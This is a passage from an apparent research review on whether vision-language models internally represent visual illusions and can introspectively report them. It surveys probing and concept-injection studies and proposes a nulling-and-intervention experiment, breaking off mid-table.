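The information isn't always easy to read, however. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that probes on the visual features recovered counts well but rarely recovered complete answers on two of its tasks. Those probes averaged the features over each view, so they may have missed information about particular locations. In *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read properties such as colour, shape and material from eight models. Probes on Qwen2-VL were nearly perfect for many properties, but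 those on LLaVA-1.5-7B did only slightly better than control probes trained on shuffled labels.

Still, these studies make Watanabe and colleagues' account more plausible, because language models evidently can receive a correct value and give a wrong answer. But if this happens with depth, style and counting, a correct value in the encoder and a wrong answer for the Watanabe figure may have nothing to do with illusions. Qwen may fail to use the angle of the line, as other models fail to use depth, and instead give a number near the middle.

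### An illusion signal in networks that remove noise

Ranka and Chopra looked for the illusory value itself, but mainly in image generators that work by removing noise, rather than in vision-language models. These generators take in a picture and produce a picture, and can't answer a question about how anything looks. The study can show what sort of signal an illusion may leave in a network, but not whether a model like Qwen has such a signal.

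They used 35 colour illusions from GVIL, each with two identical patches in different surroundings, and compared the activations at the two patches in every layer. In their main network, trained on photographs of churches, the difference was clearest at the bottleneck, the narrow middle part where the network compresses the picture most. The effect size there was 0.66 (the average difference divided by how much it varied between images).

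The difference peaked in different places in different networks. The peak was near the output in a network trained on bedrooms, and in block 26 of a 28-block transformer. Peak effects in the trained image generators ranged from 0.57 to 0.98, compared with 0.21 to 0.49 in image classifiers. Ranka and Chopra conclude that learning to remove noise matters more than the design of the network. Training may not be the whole explanation, because one untrained copy of the transformer had a slightly larger effect than the trained one.

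To test whether the signal matters inside the network, the researchers switched off 140 channels in a bottleneck layer that responded strongly to the illusions. (A channel is one of the many maps of numbers that make up a layer's activations.) This reduced the illusion signal in a nearby layer by 43.8%, compared with an average of 4.7% when they switched off 140 random channels. The comparison somewhat favors the selected channels, because the researchers chose them using the same 35 images. When they chose channels on some images and tested them on others, the typical reduction was 21.8% or 8.7%, depending on how they divided the images.

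Activations at two patches can differ even if the model doesn't represent the patches as looking different, because the activations also carry information about each patch's surroundings, which differ by design. Ranka and Chopra therefore compared the activations with FLODOG, a model that predicts how bright each part of a picture appears to people. On grey patches against different backgrounds, the correlation reached 0.78 in the best layer, and on a grid illusion it reached 0.70. On the 35 colour illusions, the average correlation was about zero.

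The failure on colour is no surprise, because FLODOG deals only with brightness. But the main signal and the channel experiment come from the colour illusions, and the match to human perception comes from grey ones, so there is no evidence yet that the colour signal matches the colours people see.

The signal also seems to stay inside the network. Ranka and Chopra took a network's activations from an illusion, inserted them while the network processed the version without the inducers, and checked whether the patches in the resulting picture became lighter or darker. In four networks the change was close to zero. Ranka and Chopra call such signals "perceptual phantoms" because they affect internal processing but not the resulting picture.

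Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. As a check, the researchers inserted a large artificial change in brightness, and in the single-step version of the test that change didn't reach the picture either. That version therefore can't show that the illusion signal is unusual. Switching off the 140 channels while the network processed the illusion itself is a better test, and it didn't reduce the difference between the patches in the picture. A network trained to restore pictures should reproduce two equal patches as equal.

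Ranka and Chopra's result is roughly the opposite of Watanabe and colleagues'. Qwen seems to represent the true value internally, even though its answer resembles the human error. The image generators' output stays true to the original, but they contain an internal signal that may resemble the human error. Neither study has found separate internal estimates of how a figure is and how it looks.

### What representing both would require

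The true value is easier to find than the illusory one. The two lines in a Müller-Lyer drawing have equal lengths in the pixels, and a probe can probably recover this from any activations detailed enough to describe the drawing. Showing that the model also represents how the lines look requires finding a second pair of lengths, such as 330 pixels for one line and 300 for the other. The difference between them should grow as the fins get longer, even though the lines stay the same, and disappear when the fins are removed. It should also appear with figures the model has never read about, because otherwise the model could be recalling a fact about a familiar illusion.

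The two values must also be available at the same time. In Watanabe and colleagues' account, "1" leads around layer 40, but "5" has overtaken it by the last layer. That could be a single calculation in which later layers revise an early candidate. Someone who adds up a bill correctly and then miscorrects the total has had two totals in mind, but never regards one as the apparent total and the other as the real one.

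A model that represents both values would have to use one for how long the line looks and the other for how long it is. Changing the illusory value in its activations from 330 to 300 should then change its answer to "Which looks longer?" but not its answer to "Which is actually longer?", and changing the true value should do the reverse. Otherwise, the model may just contain two conflicting estimates of the same length. Watanabe and colleagues asked only where the line would go, which is a physical question. Even if later work confirms that Qwen overwrites the right dot, that would explain how the model gets a fact wrong but not show whether it has a separate estimate of how the line looks.

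## Whether models can report internal states and tell them from what they see

Even if a model has a separate estimate of how long a Müller-Lyer line looks, to report it as an appearance the model must include it in its answer without mistaking it for a fact about the drawing. None of the illusion studies described so far tests this. The nearest evidence comes from concept injection, in which researchers add a concept to a model's activations and then ask the model about it. Some models can sometimes name the concept, but when they also have a picture to describe, they easily confuse the concept with something in the picture.

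### Injected concepts in text-only experiments

Lindsey ran the best-known version of this test on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey found the direction for a word such as "bread" by recording a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

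The model succeeded only if it reported detecting a thought before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have worked out the answer by reading its own words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected the concept at a good strength about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Without an injection, the publicly released Claude models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

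Most attempts failed. After an injection of "ocean", one model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the models sometimes treated the concept as something in front of them. For example, after an injection of "dust", one model remarked on a faint speck of dust.

The 20% figure may understate what models register, because it counts only their written answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, stopped the injection, and then asked about it. The model nearly always answers "no", so they measured the probability of "yes" instead of collecting answers.

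When they only described the experiment, an injection raised that probability from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how information about earlier activations could reach the model's answer, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The logit lens showed a much stronger signal inside the model, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% a few layers before the end and then fell steeply.

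The same document lowered the accuracy of a larger Llama model from 75.2% to 37.9%, which casts doubt on the idea that the Qwen model needed to learn that introspection was possible. The Qwen model's best accuracy, 84%, came from a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", preceded by meaningless filler text. Injections also shifted the model's answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, so part of the effect may be a change in how the model answers when it is unsure.

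### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open-weight models with 821 concepts. Among coherent answers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection at most 53.9% of the time and named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, depending on the layer. For Llama 3.1 405B, the maximums were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 and 50 such trials.

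Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", whatever concept Lederman and Mahowald had injected. A model with partial access to the concept might instead have guessed something related, such as "boat" for "ocean". Correct guesses also tended to come later in the answer than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it reported an injection about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often, especially when they had injected it in later layers.

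Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. When a model does name the right concept, the injection has probably just pushed it towards talking about that concept. They still count the detection as introspection. The results from their controls are a reason for some caution. At a setting where detection worked well, Qwen also said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question.

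For an illusion, "the left line looks longer" is a report of content. A signal that something is unusual would not identify which line is affected or whether it looks longer or shorter.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have some evidence that the content of an injection can reach a model's reports. They gave their Qwen model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts after the injection had ended, and measured which number it favoured. With the best prompt, the result carried about half the information needed to identify the injected concept every time. The model identified "programming" almost perfectly but never "cats" or "bread". In response to such findings, Lederman and Mahowald argue that the effects of an injection can persist in a model without the model recognising them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

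In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether the models detect an internal change. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported injections in these trials too. Singh and colleagues then let the models choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "neither". The models may therefore be detecting anything unusual, whether in the text or in their activations.

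Zou and colleagues think detecting an anomaly can be introspection, rather than an alternative to it, provided the report meets Lindsey's criteria. To check whether words alone could produce correct answers in their ten-position test, they also put the concept's name in the text at one of the positions, without any injection. The resulting answers were not accurate.

The disagreement over the word "introspection" matters little for illusions. An injection disturbs the model's activations in a way it never encountered in training, whereas a bias in judging length would be part of its normal processing, so a mechanism that detects unusual activations would probably not detect the bias.

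Singh and colleagues separately criticize experiments that don't inject anything. In one type, a model sees example sentences with labels researchers computed from its own activations, then has to label new sentences. Success may not require introspection, since simple classifiers did as well using only the words of the input. When Singh and colleagues made the labels independent of the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always guessing the more common label. Tests that use illusions have the same weakness, since a model could correctly report how the lines look using the fins alone.

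### How a change becomes a report

Several studies from 2026 trace what happens between an injection and an answer. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found features that seem to make "no" the default answer to questions about injections. The most important of these features became less active as the injection got stronger. Many other features each carried a little evidence of the injection, and no small group of them was necessary for detection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues recount that when Macar and colleagues removed directions associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

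Zou and colleagues found a similar division in attention heads. What they call gate heads influence whether a model reports any change, and one or two later heads, the router heads, help select the position it names. When the researchers reset the gate heads' outputs to their values without an injection, the models reported a position less often, even when the router heads still carried the right one. A model can therefore have the information for a correct report and still answer "none".

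A correct report is less impressive when the information is easy to find. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered one of nine sentences inside a model and asked which one it was. Before training, when the model's weights were random, a linear probe found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model guessed at chance. By the end of base training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. A strong injection leaves a trace that is easy to read, so locating it is weak evidence that a model could report something subtler, such as an estimate of length.

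### Whether a model knows itself better than another model does

Another kind of test compares how well a model and a second model predict the first one's behaviour, without altering any activations. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second predicted it, which suggests that it used information the second could not learn from the records. But the models struggled when the behaviour involved long outputs such as stories, and training them to predict themselves did not make them better at related tasks.

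Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for the same advantage in self-prediction in 21 open-weight models, without training them for it. They compared what each model said about sentences, such as whether they were grammatical, with the probabilities it assigned to those sentences. Similar models predicted each other well. According to Lindsey's summary, a model's only advantage in predicting itself was that it is most similar to itself.

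A model that predicts its own answers better than any outsider might still not be monitoring itself. Singh and colleagues point out that it could make the prediction by doing the task and reporting the result. For example, a model shown an illusion and asked "Which line would you call longer?" could answer by comparing the lines, without representing anything about its own estimates.

### Reality monitoring

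When people remember a conversation, they usually know whether it took place or they only imagined it. The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye called this ability reality monitoring in 1981. Memories of imagined events tend to have less sensory detail and more traces of the thinking that produced them, which helps people distinguish them from memories of real events. Researchers have linked failures of reality monitoring to hallucinations and delusions.

 

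*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a human test into a text-only version for six models from the Gemma and Llama families. In each trial, a model either copied a word that the researchers supplied or made up a word itself, and later had to identify where the word had come from. When asked immediately, the models always recognised their own words. When asked after a block of trials, without feedback, they correctly identified the source of about 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own. Guessing would give 50%, so they tended to attribute their own words to someone else. People doing a similar task also tend to mistake imagined words for ones they have seen.

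In that experiment, every word was somewhere in the conversation, but an injected concept isn't, so a model has to distinguish it from the input by some other means. To test this, Lindsey injected a concept while Claude models read an unrelated sentence and, in separate runs, asked them either to name the word they were thinking about or to copy the sentence exactly. All the models performed well above chance on both tasks, so the concept had not replaced what they read. But the result was fragile, as dropping the words "Answer immediately" made the Opus models perform much worse.

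A sentence is easy to keep separate from an injected concept, because a model can copy the sentence word for word. A picture, however, reaches the language model as vectors that it has to interpret, and an injected concept could alter that interpretation.

### An injected concept and a picture together

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, brought concept injection to vision-language models. They varied the picture and the injected concept independently. A model might receive a plain grey image or a picture of a laptop, with the concept "airplane" injected or nothing injected at all. It then had to fill in three fields:

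- SEEN, one word for the main object in the picture.
- INJECTED, "yes" or "no".
- THOUGHT, one word for the injected concept.

With the laptop and the airplane, the correct answers are "laptop", "yes" and "airplane". The prompt told the model that an injected thought is separate from the image.

The researchers set the strength of each injection relative to the activation they were changing:

new activation = old activation + α × (length of old activation) × (concept direction)

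The concept direction has a length of 1, so with α = 0.2 the added vector is 20% as long as the original activation. In most tests, the researchers added it only at the positions where the answer begins and at each word of the answer, so the concept was never present in the image or the question.

They tested six models with up to 150 concepts that are easy to picture, such as dogs and pianos. The main one was Google's Gemma-3-27B, whose language model has 62 layers. When Gemma was shown a grey image and a concept was injected at layer 37, it reported an injection in 44.7% of trials. In 34.7% of trials, it also named the concept as a thought without listing it as something seen. It gave three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection (0.3%), and it never reported an injection when the injected direction was random and of the same strength.

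An injection could make a model say "airplane" without the model recognising anything. To measure this, the researchers repeated the injections but asked for the first word that came to mind, with no mention of injected thoughts. Gemma gave the exact concept word in only 3.3% of these trials, compared with 31.3% when they asked about thoughts. (The 34.7% figure also includes near matches.)

None of the other models passed this check, as the table shows. All figures are percentages of trials.

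| Model | Reports an injection | Names the exact concept as a thought | Names it when asked for any word | Lists it as seen | Names it as a thought beside another object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7 | 31.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7 | 0.7 | 21.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
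| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0 | 5.3 | not measurable | 48.7 | 16.0 |

Qwen3-VL-8B detected most injections but could hardly ever name what was injected, much like the large text models that guessed "apple". LLaVA did not follow the format of the comparison prompt, so there is no way to tell whether its few correct answers are more than the injection alone would produce.

Gemma's result is good evidence that asking about thoughts changes what it reports, but weaker evidence that it recognises the concept. A model asked for any word may have a default answer, so a prompt about injected thoughts might simply leave more room for the injection to influence the next word. The researchers also ran no trials like those of Singh and colleagues, which put the concept in the text.

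### When the injected concept appears as something seen

Even Gemma often misidentified the source of an injected concept. With a grey image, it listed the concept as a visible object in 22.7% of trials. Doubling the injection strength raised this to 51%, so a stronger injection was not simply easier to recognise as internal.

Gemma almost stopped reporting injected concepts correctly when the image showed an object. If the object was unrelated to the injected concept, Gemma usually named the object correctly, but it reported an injection in only 15.3% of trials and correctly named the concept as a thought in 2.7%. Photographs had the same effect as generated pictures. At layer 33, Gemma still reported an injection about 45% of the time with an object present, but it named both the object and the concept correctly in only about 9% of trials.

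LLaVA changed in the opposite direction, from 6.7% with a grey image to 16.0% with an object. The answer format may explain this. A grey image leaves the SEEN field without an obvious answer, and LLaVA often put the injected concept there. Once a real object filled that field, LLaVA had to report the concept in another field or omit it.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also found that changing a few words of the prompt affected whether Gemma reported the concept as a thought or as seen. When they removed the sentence saying that thoughts are separate from the image, Gemma's rate of correct thought reports fell from 34.7% to 10.0%, and in 65% of trials it listed the concept as seen. The rate fell to zero when they asked about the injection before the picture. It also fell to zero with an introduction adapted from Lindsey's prompt, and Gemma then listed the concept as seen about half the time.

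Gemma also mistook what it saw for injected thoughts. With one rewording, it reported an injected thought for 93% of ordinary pictures, although the researchers had injected nothing. The reported thoughts were associations with the visible object, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. These associations may really have been active inside the model.

### Concepts that enter with the picture

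The earlier injections acted on the model's answer. Tests in which the researchers changed how the model processed the picture are more relevant to illusions. For these tests, they computed new directions from the models' responses to images, because directions derived from text had no useful effect at the image tokens. They added the new directions either inside Gemma's vision encoder or at the image tokens in its language model.

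Gemma described the injected concepts as visible. After an injection in the encoder, it listed the concept as seen in up to 43% of trials with a grey image, and it never reported an injected thought. Injections at the image tokens produced visual reports in 62% of trials at layer 5 and 47% to 49% at layer 21. Gemma reported an injection in at most 2% of these trials.

Injecting random directions into the same image tokens had almost the opposite effect. At a higher strength, they led Gemma to report an injection in up to 46% of trials, without naming a concept. So Gemma can detect a disturbance in the image tokens, but it describes the disturbance as an object when it resembles one.

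Gemma may not have been able to do better. Activations that represent a pizza at the image tokens are roughly what a picture of a pizza would produce, and the language model receives no other information about the image. A person whose visual system produced a convincing image of a pizza might also say they saw one.

The same injections affected ordinary descriptions, even when the prompt didn't mention thoughts. For each of 108 photographs, the researchers picked an object that was not in it, added the direction for that object at the image tokens, and asked for a one-sentence caption. The absent object appeared in 87% of these captions, compared with none without an injection. For example, a caption for a zebra photograph mentioned pizzas.

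Yet when the researchers asked directly whether the absent object was in the photograph, Gemma answered "yes" only 12% to 19% of the time after an injection, up from 7% before. Injecting an unrelated object or a random direction caused similar increases. The form of the question can therefore determine whether a change in the model's visual processing affects its answer. Asking a model to choose between "same" and "different" might miss an illusion that a free description would reveal, or the reverse.

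### Why some correct reports disappear

When Gemma does not report a thought, it may have lost the concept, be withholding it, or have already attributed it to the picture. The researchers used two interventions to distinguish these possibilities.

In one experiment, the researchers showed Gemma a picture of an object and injected a different concept at layer 37, the combination that had nearly eliminated correct reports. They then replaced the activations at all the image tokens with those from a grey image, from a chosen layer through the last. From that layer on, other tokens could receive information only from the grey image, though they kept any they had already received from the real picture.

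Replacing the picture from layer 5 or 15 onward restored correct reports to about 33%, close to the rate for a grey image. Replacing it from layer 25 or later left correct reports below 3%, and Gemma now listed the injected concept as something it saw in 69% to 77% of trials. Between layers 15 and 25, the positions where Gemma writes its answer must therefore receive information from the picture that interferes with reporting a thought.

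Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues suggest that by layer 25 the model has registered that it is looking at something, and that if they then remove the object, the injected concept takes its place. That would explain why Gemma more often lists the concept as seen in this case than when the image is grey from the start. They didn't measure a separate signal for "there is an object here", so this explanation remains a conjecture.

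Their other intervention acted on the decision to report. For half of the concepts, they compared activations at layer 45 in trials where Gemma leaned towards "yes" and trials where it leaned towards "no", with a concept injected in both. They then added the difference while Gemma answered questions about the other half. Its effect depended on the prompt:

| Prompt | Effect of adding the direction |
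|---|---|
| Asks about the injection first | Correct thought reports rose from 0% to 38.7% |
| Standard | False alarms rose to 83%, with "thoughts" such as "apple" |
| Adapted from Lindsey | "Yes" answers rose to 39%, but correct thought reports reached only 2.7% |

With the first prompt, the concept was apparently still available to Gemma, but Gemma failed to report it. This resembles the default "no" that Macar and colleagues found. The prompt adapted from Lindsey made Gemma more likely to report an injection but did not correct its mistake about where the concept came from. In 49% of trials, Gemma still listed the concept as something it had seen.

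The restored reports don't show whether Gemma recognised the concept before it said "yes". The injection continued while Gemma wrote its answer, so the injection could have supplied the word for the next field after Gemma had already written "yes". Lederman and Mahowald's account of text models would predict this.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also tried a visual version of another of Lindsey's tests. Lindsey had inserted a random word into a model's response and asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The Claude models usually answered no, but some accepted the word more often if Lindsey had injected the matching concept beforehand. In the visual version, Gemma rejected a wrong name for the visible object 99% of the time, and injecting the matching concept led it to accept the name in at most 1.3% of trials. Gemma seems to have decided by checking the name against the picture,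 making little use of its own earlier state.

These interventions were all done on one model, Gemma, and the concepts were all concrete nouns. Still, the difference between the two routes was large. Gemma sometimes reported a concept as a thought when it was added to its answer, but almost never when it was added to its picture.

### Telling a picture from a sentence

A model might at least be able to track whether a piece of information came from the picture or the text. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) studied this in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*. They could flip some of the models' predictions by intervening on tokens related to the type of input, which suggests that models use those tokens to track sources.

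The ability to track its inputs would help a model with part of the problem. If a prompt states that two lines are equal and the picture seems to show otherwise, the model could tell which claim came from the prompt and which from the picture. But the actual and apparent lengths of a Müller-Lyer line both come from the same picture, so to separate them, the model would have to distinguish what the picture contains from what its own processing has added.

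### Consequences for reports of appearance

None of these researchers injected an illusion, so the following is an inference. If the Müller-Lyer fins distort a model's estimate of length while it processes the picture, the distorted value reaches the language model by the same route as the pizzas in the zebra photograph, and the model would probably report it as a fact about the drawing. If someone asked how the lines look, the model might answer "the left line looks longer", but it would mean the same thing as "the left line is longer".

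A distorted length may be even harder to identify than an injected object, because a line of 330 pixels is ordinary in a drawing of lines, while a pizza is out of place in a photograph of a zebra. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected a concept that matched the visible object, Gemma almost always listed it as seen but, at layer 37, also reported it as a thought only about 1% of the time. An illusory length likewise concerns something that is in the picture.

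The inference fails if the distortion arises somewhere else. Watanabe and colleagues traced their Qwen model's error to late layers of the language model. A bias there would be more like the concepts injected into Gemma's answers, which Gemma did sometimes report as thoughts. Small errors of length may also behave differently from whole objects, and biases learned in training may differ from anything a researcher adds.

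People start out much like Gemma. Someone who has never seen the Müller-Lyer figure will say that one line is longer and mean it as a fact about the drawing. They start to treat the difference as a matter of how the lines look only after measuring them. So a model that reports a distorted length as a fact has not failed at anything people can do unaided. The informative case is a model that has learned that the lines are equal and still has the distorted estimate. Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 in that situation and it gave the right sort of answers, but the figures were famous, and nobody compared its answers with its activations.

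## How an experiment could tie an appearance report to an internal state

No published study appears to have changed an illusory value inside a vision-language model and then asked the model both how the picture looks and how it actually is. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues came closest, because they changed the activations while keeping the picture the same, but they injected objects such as pizzas, not illusions. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, did something similar in conversations without pictures. For example, they shifted an internal measure of happiness while keeping the conversation the same, and checked whether the model's rating of its own happiness also changed.

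The design that follows is therefore a proposal. Its methods come from published studies, but nobody seems to have combined them for this purpose.

### Choosing the figure

The figure has to bias the model, and the model's training data should contain as little about the figure as possible. The Watanabe illusion is a reasonable candidate. The drawing has been online since 2018, but Watanabe and colleagues know of only one short report that treats it as an illusion, and that report came out after the release of Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

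A new figure would be safer than one the model recognises. Watanabe has released the program that drew the 25 classical illusions, with adjustable values such as the length and angle of the Müller-Lyer fins. Researchers could use it to change the drawings until the model no longer recognises them, then keep any that still bias it. The figures don't need to fool people, since a bias that people lack can't come from a human description.

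Suppose the new figure has two vertical lines, and an unfamiliar pattern around the left one makes the model judge that line to be longer than it is.

### Measuring the bias by nulling

Psychologists often measure an illusion by cancelling it, a method called nulling. If two equal lines appear to differ in length, they gradually lengthen the one that looks shorter until the observer picks each line as the longer one equally often. The difference between the lines' actual lengths at that point is the size of the illusion.

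Let x be the number of pixels by which the right line is really longer. The model sees many drawings with different values of x and must answer "left" or "right". The share of "right" answers should rise along an S-shaped curve, called a psychometric function:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/s))

P is the probability of answering "right", and m is the value of x at which P is one half. The value of s describes how gradually the answers change, so a small s means that the model reliably notices small differences. Here are some invented results:

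| Right line longer by (pixels) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" answers | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The curve that fits these numbers has m = 20 and s = 5. At x = 30, for example, it gives 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. The right line must be 20 pixels longer for the model to treat the two as equal.

Some of those 20 pixels may come from a preference for the word "left". Such preferences can be extreme. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Gemini 3.1 had to pick one of the two squares in the checker-shadow figure at random, it picked the same one in all 50 trials.

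To separate the preference from the illusion, researchers can move the pattern to the right line and fit the curve again. Suppose m changes from 20 to −16. The illusion's bias is half the difference, (20 − (−16)) / 2 = 18 pixels, and the other 2 of the original 20 pixels are the preference for "left". A control image without the pattern should then give m = 2. *Quantifying the Effect of Thermal Illusions in Virtual Reality* (2025) uses a control this way with people, subtracting the balance point without the illusion from the balance point with it.

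Curves of this kind already work for AI systems. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) fits them to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about whether it can see a pattern at different contrasts. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) uses them to find the blend of duck and rabbit at which a person or an image classifier is equally likely to choose either animal.

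Some models may never reach a balance point on a famous figure. Sun and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered about 94% of the plain controls for altered Müller-Lyer figures correctly, but only 1% of the altered figures. If a model keeps giving the textbook answer however much the lines differ, its curve will be flat. This would suggest recall, and m could not be measured.

### Finding the actual and the biased length

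A probe for the actual length is easy to train because the researchers know how long they drew each line. A probe for the biased length also needs labels, and the obvious source for them is the model's answers. Since the nulling result was 18 pixels, the researchers could label a 300-pixel line inside the pattern as 318.

Training a probe on the model's answers is circular, because the probe learns whatever predicts those answers, and in late layers that includes the answer itself. A model that had only learned to say "left" could yield just as good a probe as one that misjudged the line. The probe could also succeed by reading the true length of 300 and adding 18 whenever it detected the illusion's pattern, even if the model never represented a length of 318.

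Testing such a probe against its own readings doesn't help. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers shifted a model's activations along the direction a probe used to read an object's position, then used the same probe to confirm that the position had changed. They compared this with a shift along a direction the probe ignores. Much of the difference between the two results therefore follows from how the researchers chose the directions, and it is little evidence of what the model would answer.

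A better approach is to train the probe only on plain lines, where the biased and actual lengths should agree, and then apply it to the illusion without retraining. If the probe then reads 318 for a 300-pixel line, that number did not come from the model's answers about the illusion. Nulling is an independent check, since the probe should give equal readings for the two lines when the right line is actually 18 pixels longer.

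The researchers should take the probe's reading at the image tokens, which come before the question and so can't contain the answer to it. The timing matters because a question can itself shift the reading. In Martorell and Bianchi's experiments, asking a model to rate its state shifted the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of its last reply shifted it just as much.

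A frozen probe can still introduce its own errors, such as treating part of the pattern as line when the model doesn't. The value of 318 is only a candidate for the internal state behind the model's report until changing it also changes the report.

### Changing the biased length

The next step is to keep the picture the same, change the biased length from 318 to 300 in the activations, and ask both questions. If the model's appearance report is introspective, its answer to "Which looks longer?" should change from "left" to "same", while its answer to "Which is actually longer?" should stay the same. (The model needs "same" as an option here, unlike in the nulling test.)

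Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, offer a method for changing a graded value like this. They compress the activations into a shorter list of numbers, z, and fit a regression that predicts the value from z with weights β. The smallest change that moves the prediction to a chosen target is

Δz = β × (target − current) / ‖β‖²

where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that z has two entries and β = (3, 4), so ‖β‖² = 25. Moving from 318 to 300 requires Δz = (3, 4) × (−18) / 25 = (−2.16, −2.88). The prediction then changes by 3 × (−2.16) + 4 × (−2.88) = −18, as intended.

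They tested the method on text models, using verbs that differ in whether they favour the form "gave her a book" or "gave a book to her". When they reversed the strength of each verb's preference in the activations, its influence on the next sentence reversed too.

If nothing contradicts the model's estimate of 318, the model will treat it as the real length, and both the "is" answer and the "looks" answer should change. The prompt should therefore state the lengths as ruler measurements. The model can then answer the physical question by copying the prompt, so a steady "is" answer is weak evidence. Most of the evidence has to come from the "looks" answer, which should follow the change in the activations even though the picture and the prompt stay the same.

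The change also has to be in the right place. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* reports that replacing activations at only the last position left 90–98% of answers unchanged, and that replacing them at all the text positions changed at most 2%. In the larger models, replacing them at the image tokens alone was enough to change answers. Changing only the tokens that cover an object may not be enough. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), swapping the tokens that covered two coloured squares did not reliably change a model's answer about their order, but swapping whole strips of the image did. This suggests that an experiment with the two lines should change the tokens in a wide strip around the left line.

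The depth at which a concept is added also matters. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that adding concepts to Gemma's image tokens between layers 5 and 21 affected what it reported seeing, but adding them at the projector's output or at layer 29 or 37 did not.

Researchers would need to compare the change with changes of the same size in random directions. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that large random changes can produce apparent successes, such as turning "yes" into "no", by destroying information. It therefore excludes any strength at which random changes start to produce such successes.

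Other questions can test whether the effect is specific. Changing the biased length shouldn't affect which line the model calls thicker, and it should affect the model's report about itself more than its prediction of what most people would see. Martorell and Bianchi's results are discouraging. Changing a state moved the model's rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and emotion-related state, but in only 9 was the rating most closely associated with the probe for that state. Asking about the user instead of the model also made little difference to the ratings.

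### Comparing the model with an outside predictor

Researchers can use a second model to test for privileged access. They give it the same drawings and the first model's past answers, then have it predict the first model's answers to new drawings.

On ordinary drawings, the second model should do well whether or not the first is introspecting, because the psychometric curve has only two parameters, m and s, which anyone can fit from a record of past answers. The second model should do much worse when researchers change the biased length, because it sees the picture but not the change. Singh and colleagues accept that interventions of this kind require access to internal states, but argue that such access isn't enough for introspection. A model also uses its internal states to judge whether a film review is positive, which nobody calls introspection.

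A fairer comparison would use natural variation in the frozen probe's readings, which will probably differ slightly between drawings with the same two lengths because of colour or position. If the first model's reports track those differences better than the second model's predictions do, the first model has information about its own estimates that isn't in the record.

### What each view predicts

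The figure in every row of the table is unfamiliar, and the prompt states the measured lengths in all but the first two rows. "Bias alone" means the model has a biased estimate but doesn't treat "looks" and "is" as different questions.

| Test | Recall | Bias alone | Introspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nulling | No consistent bias | Consistent bias | Consistent bias |
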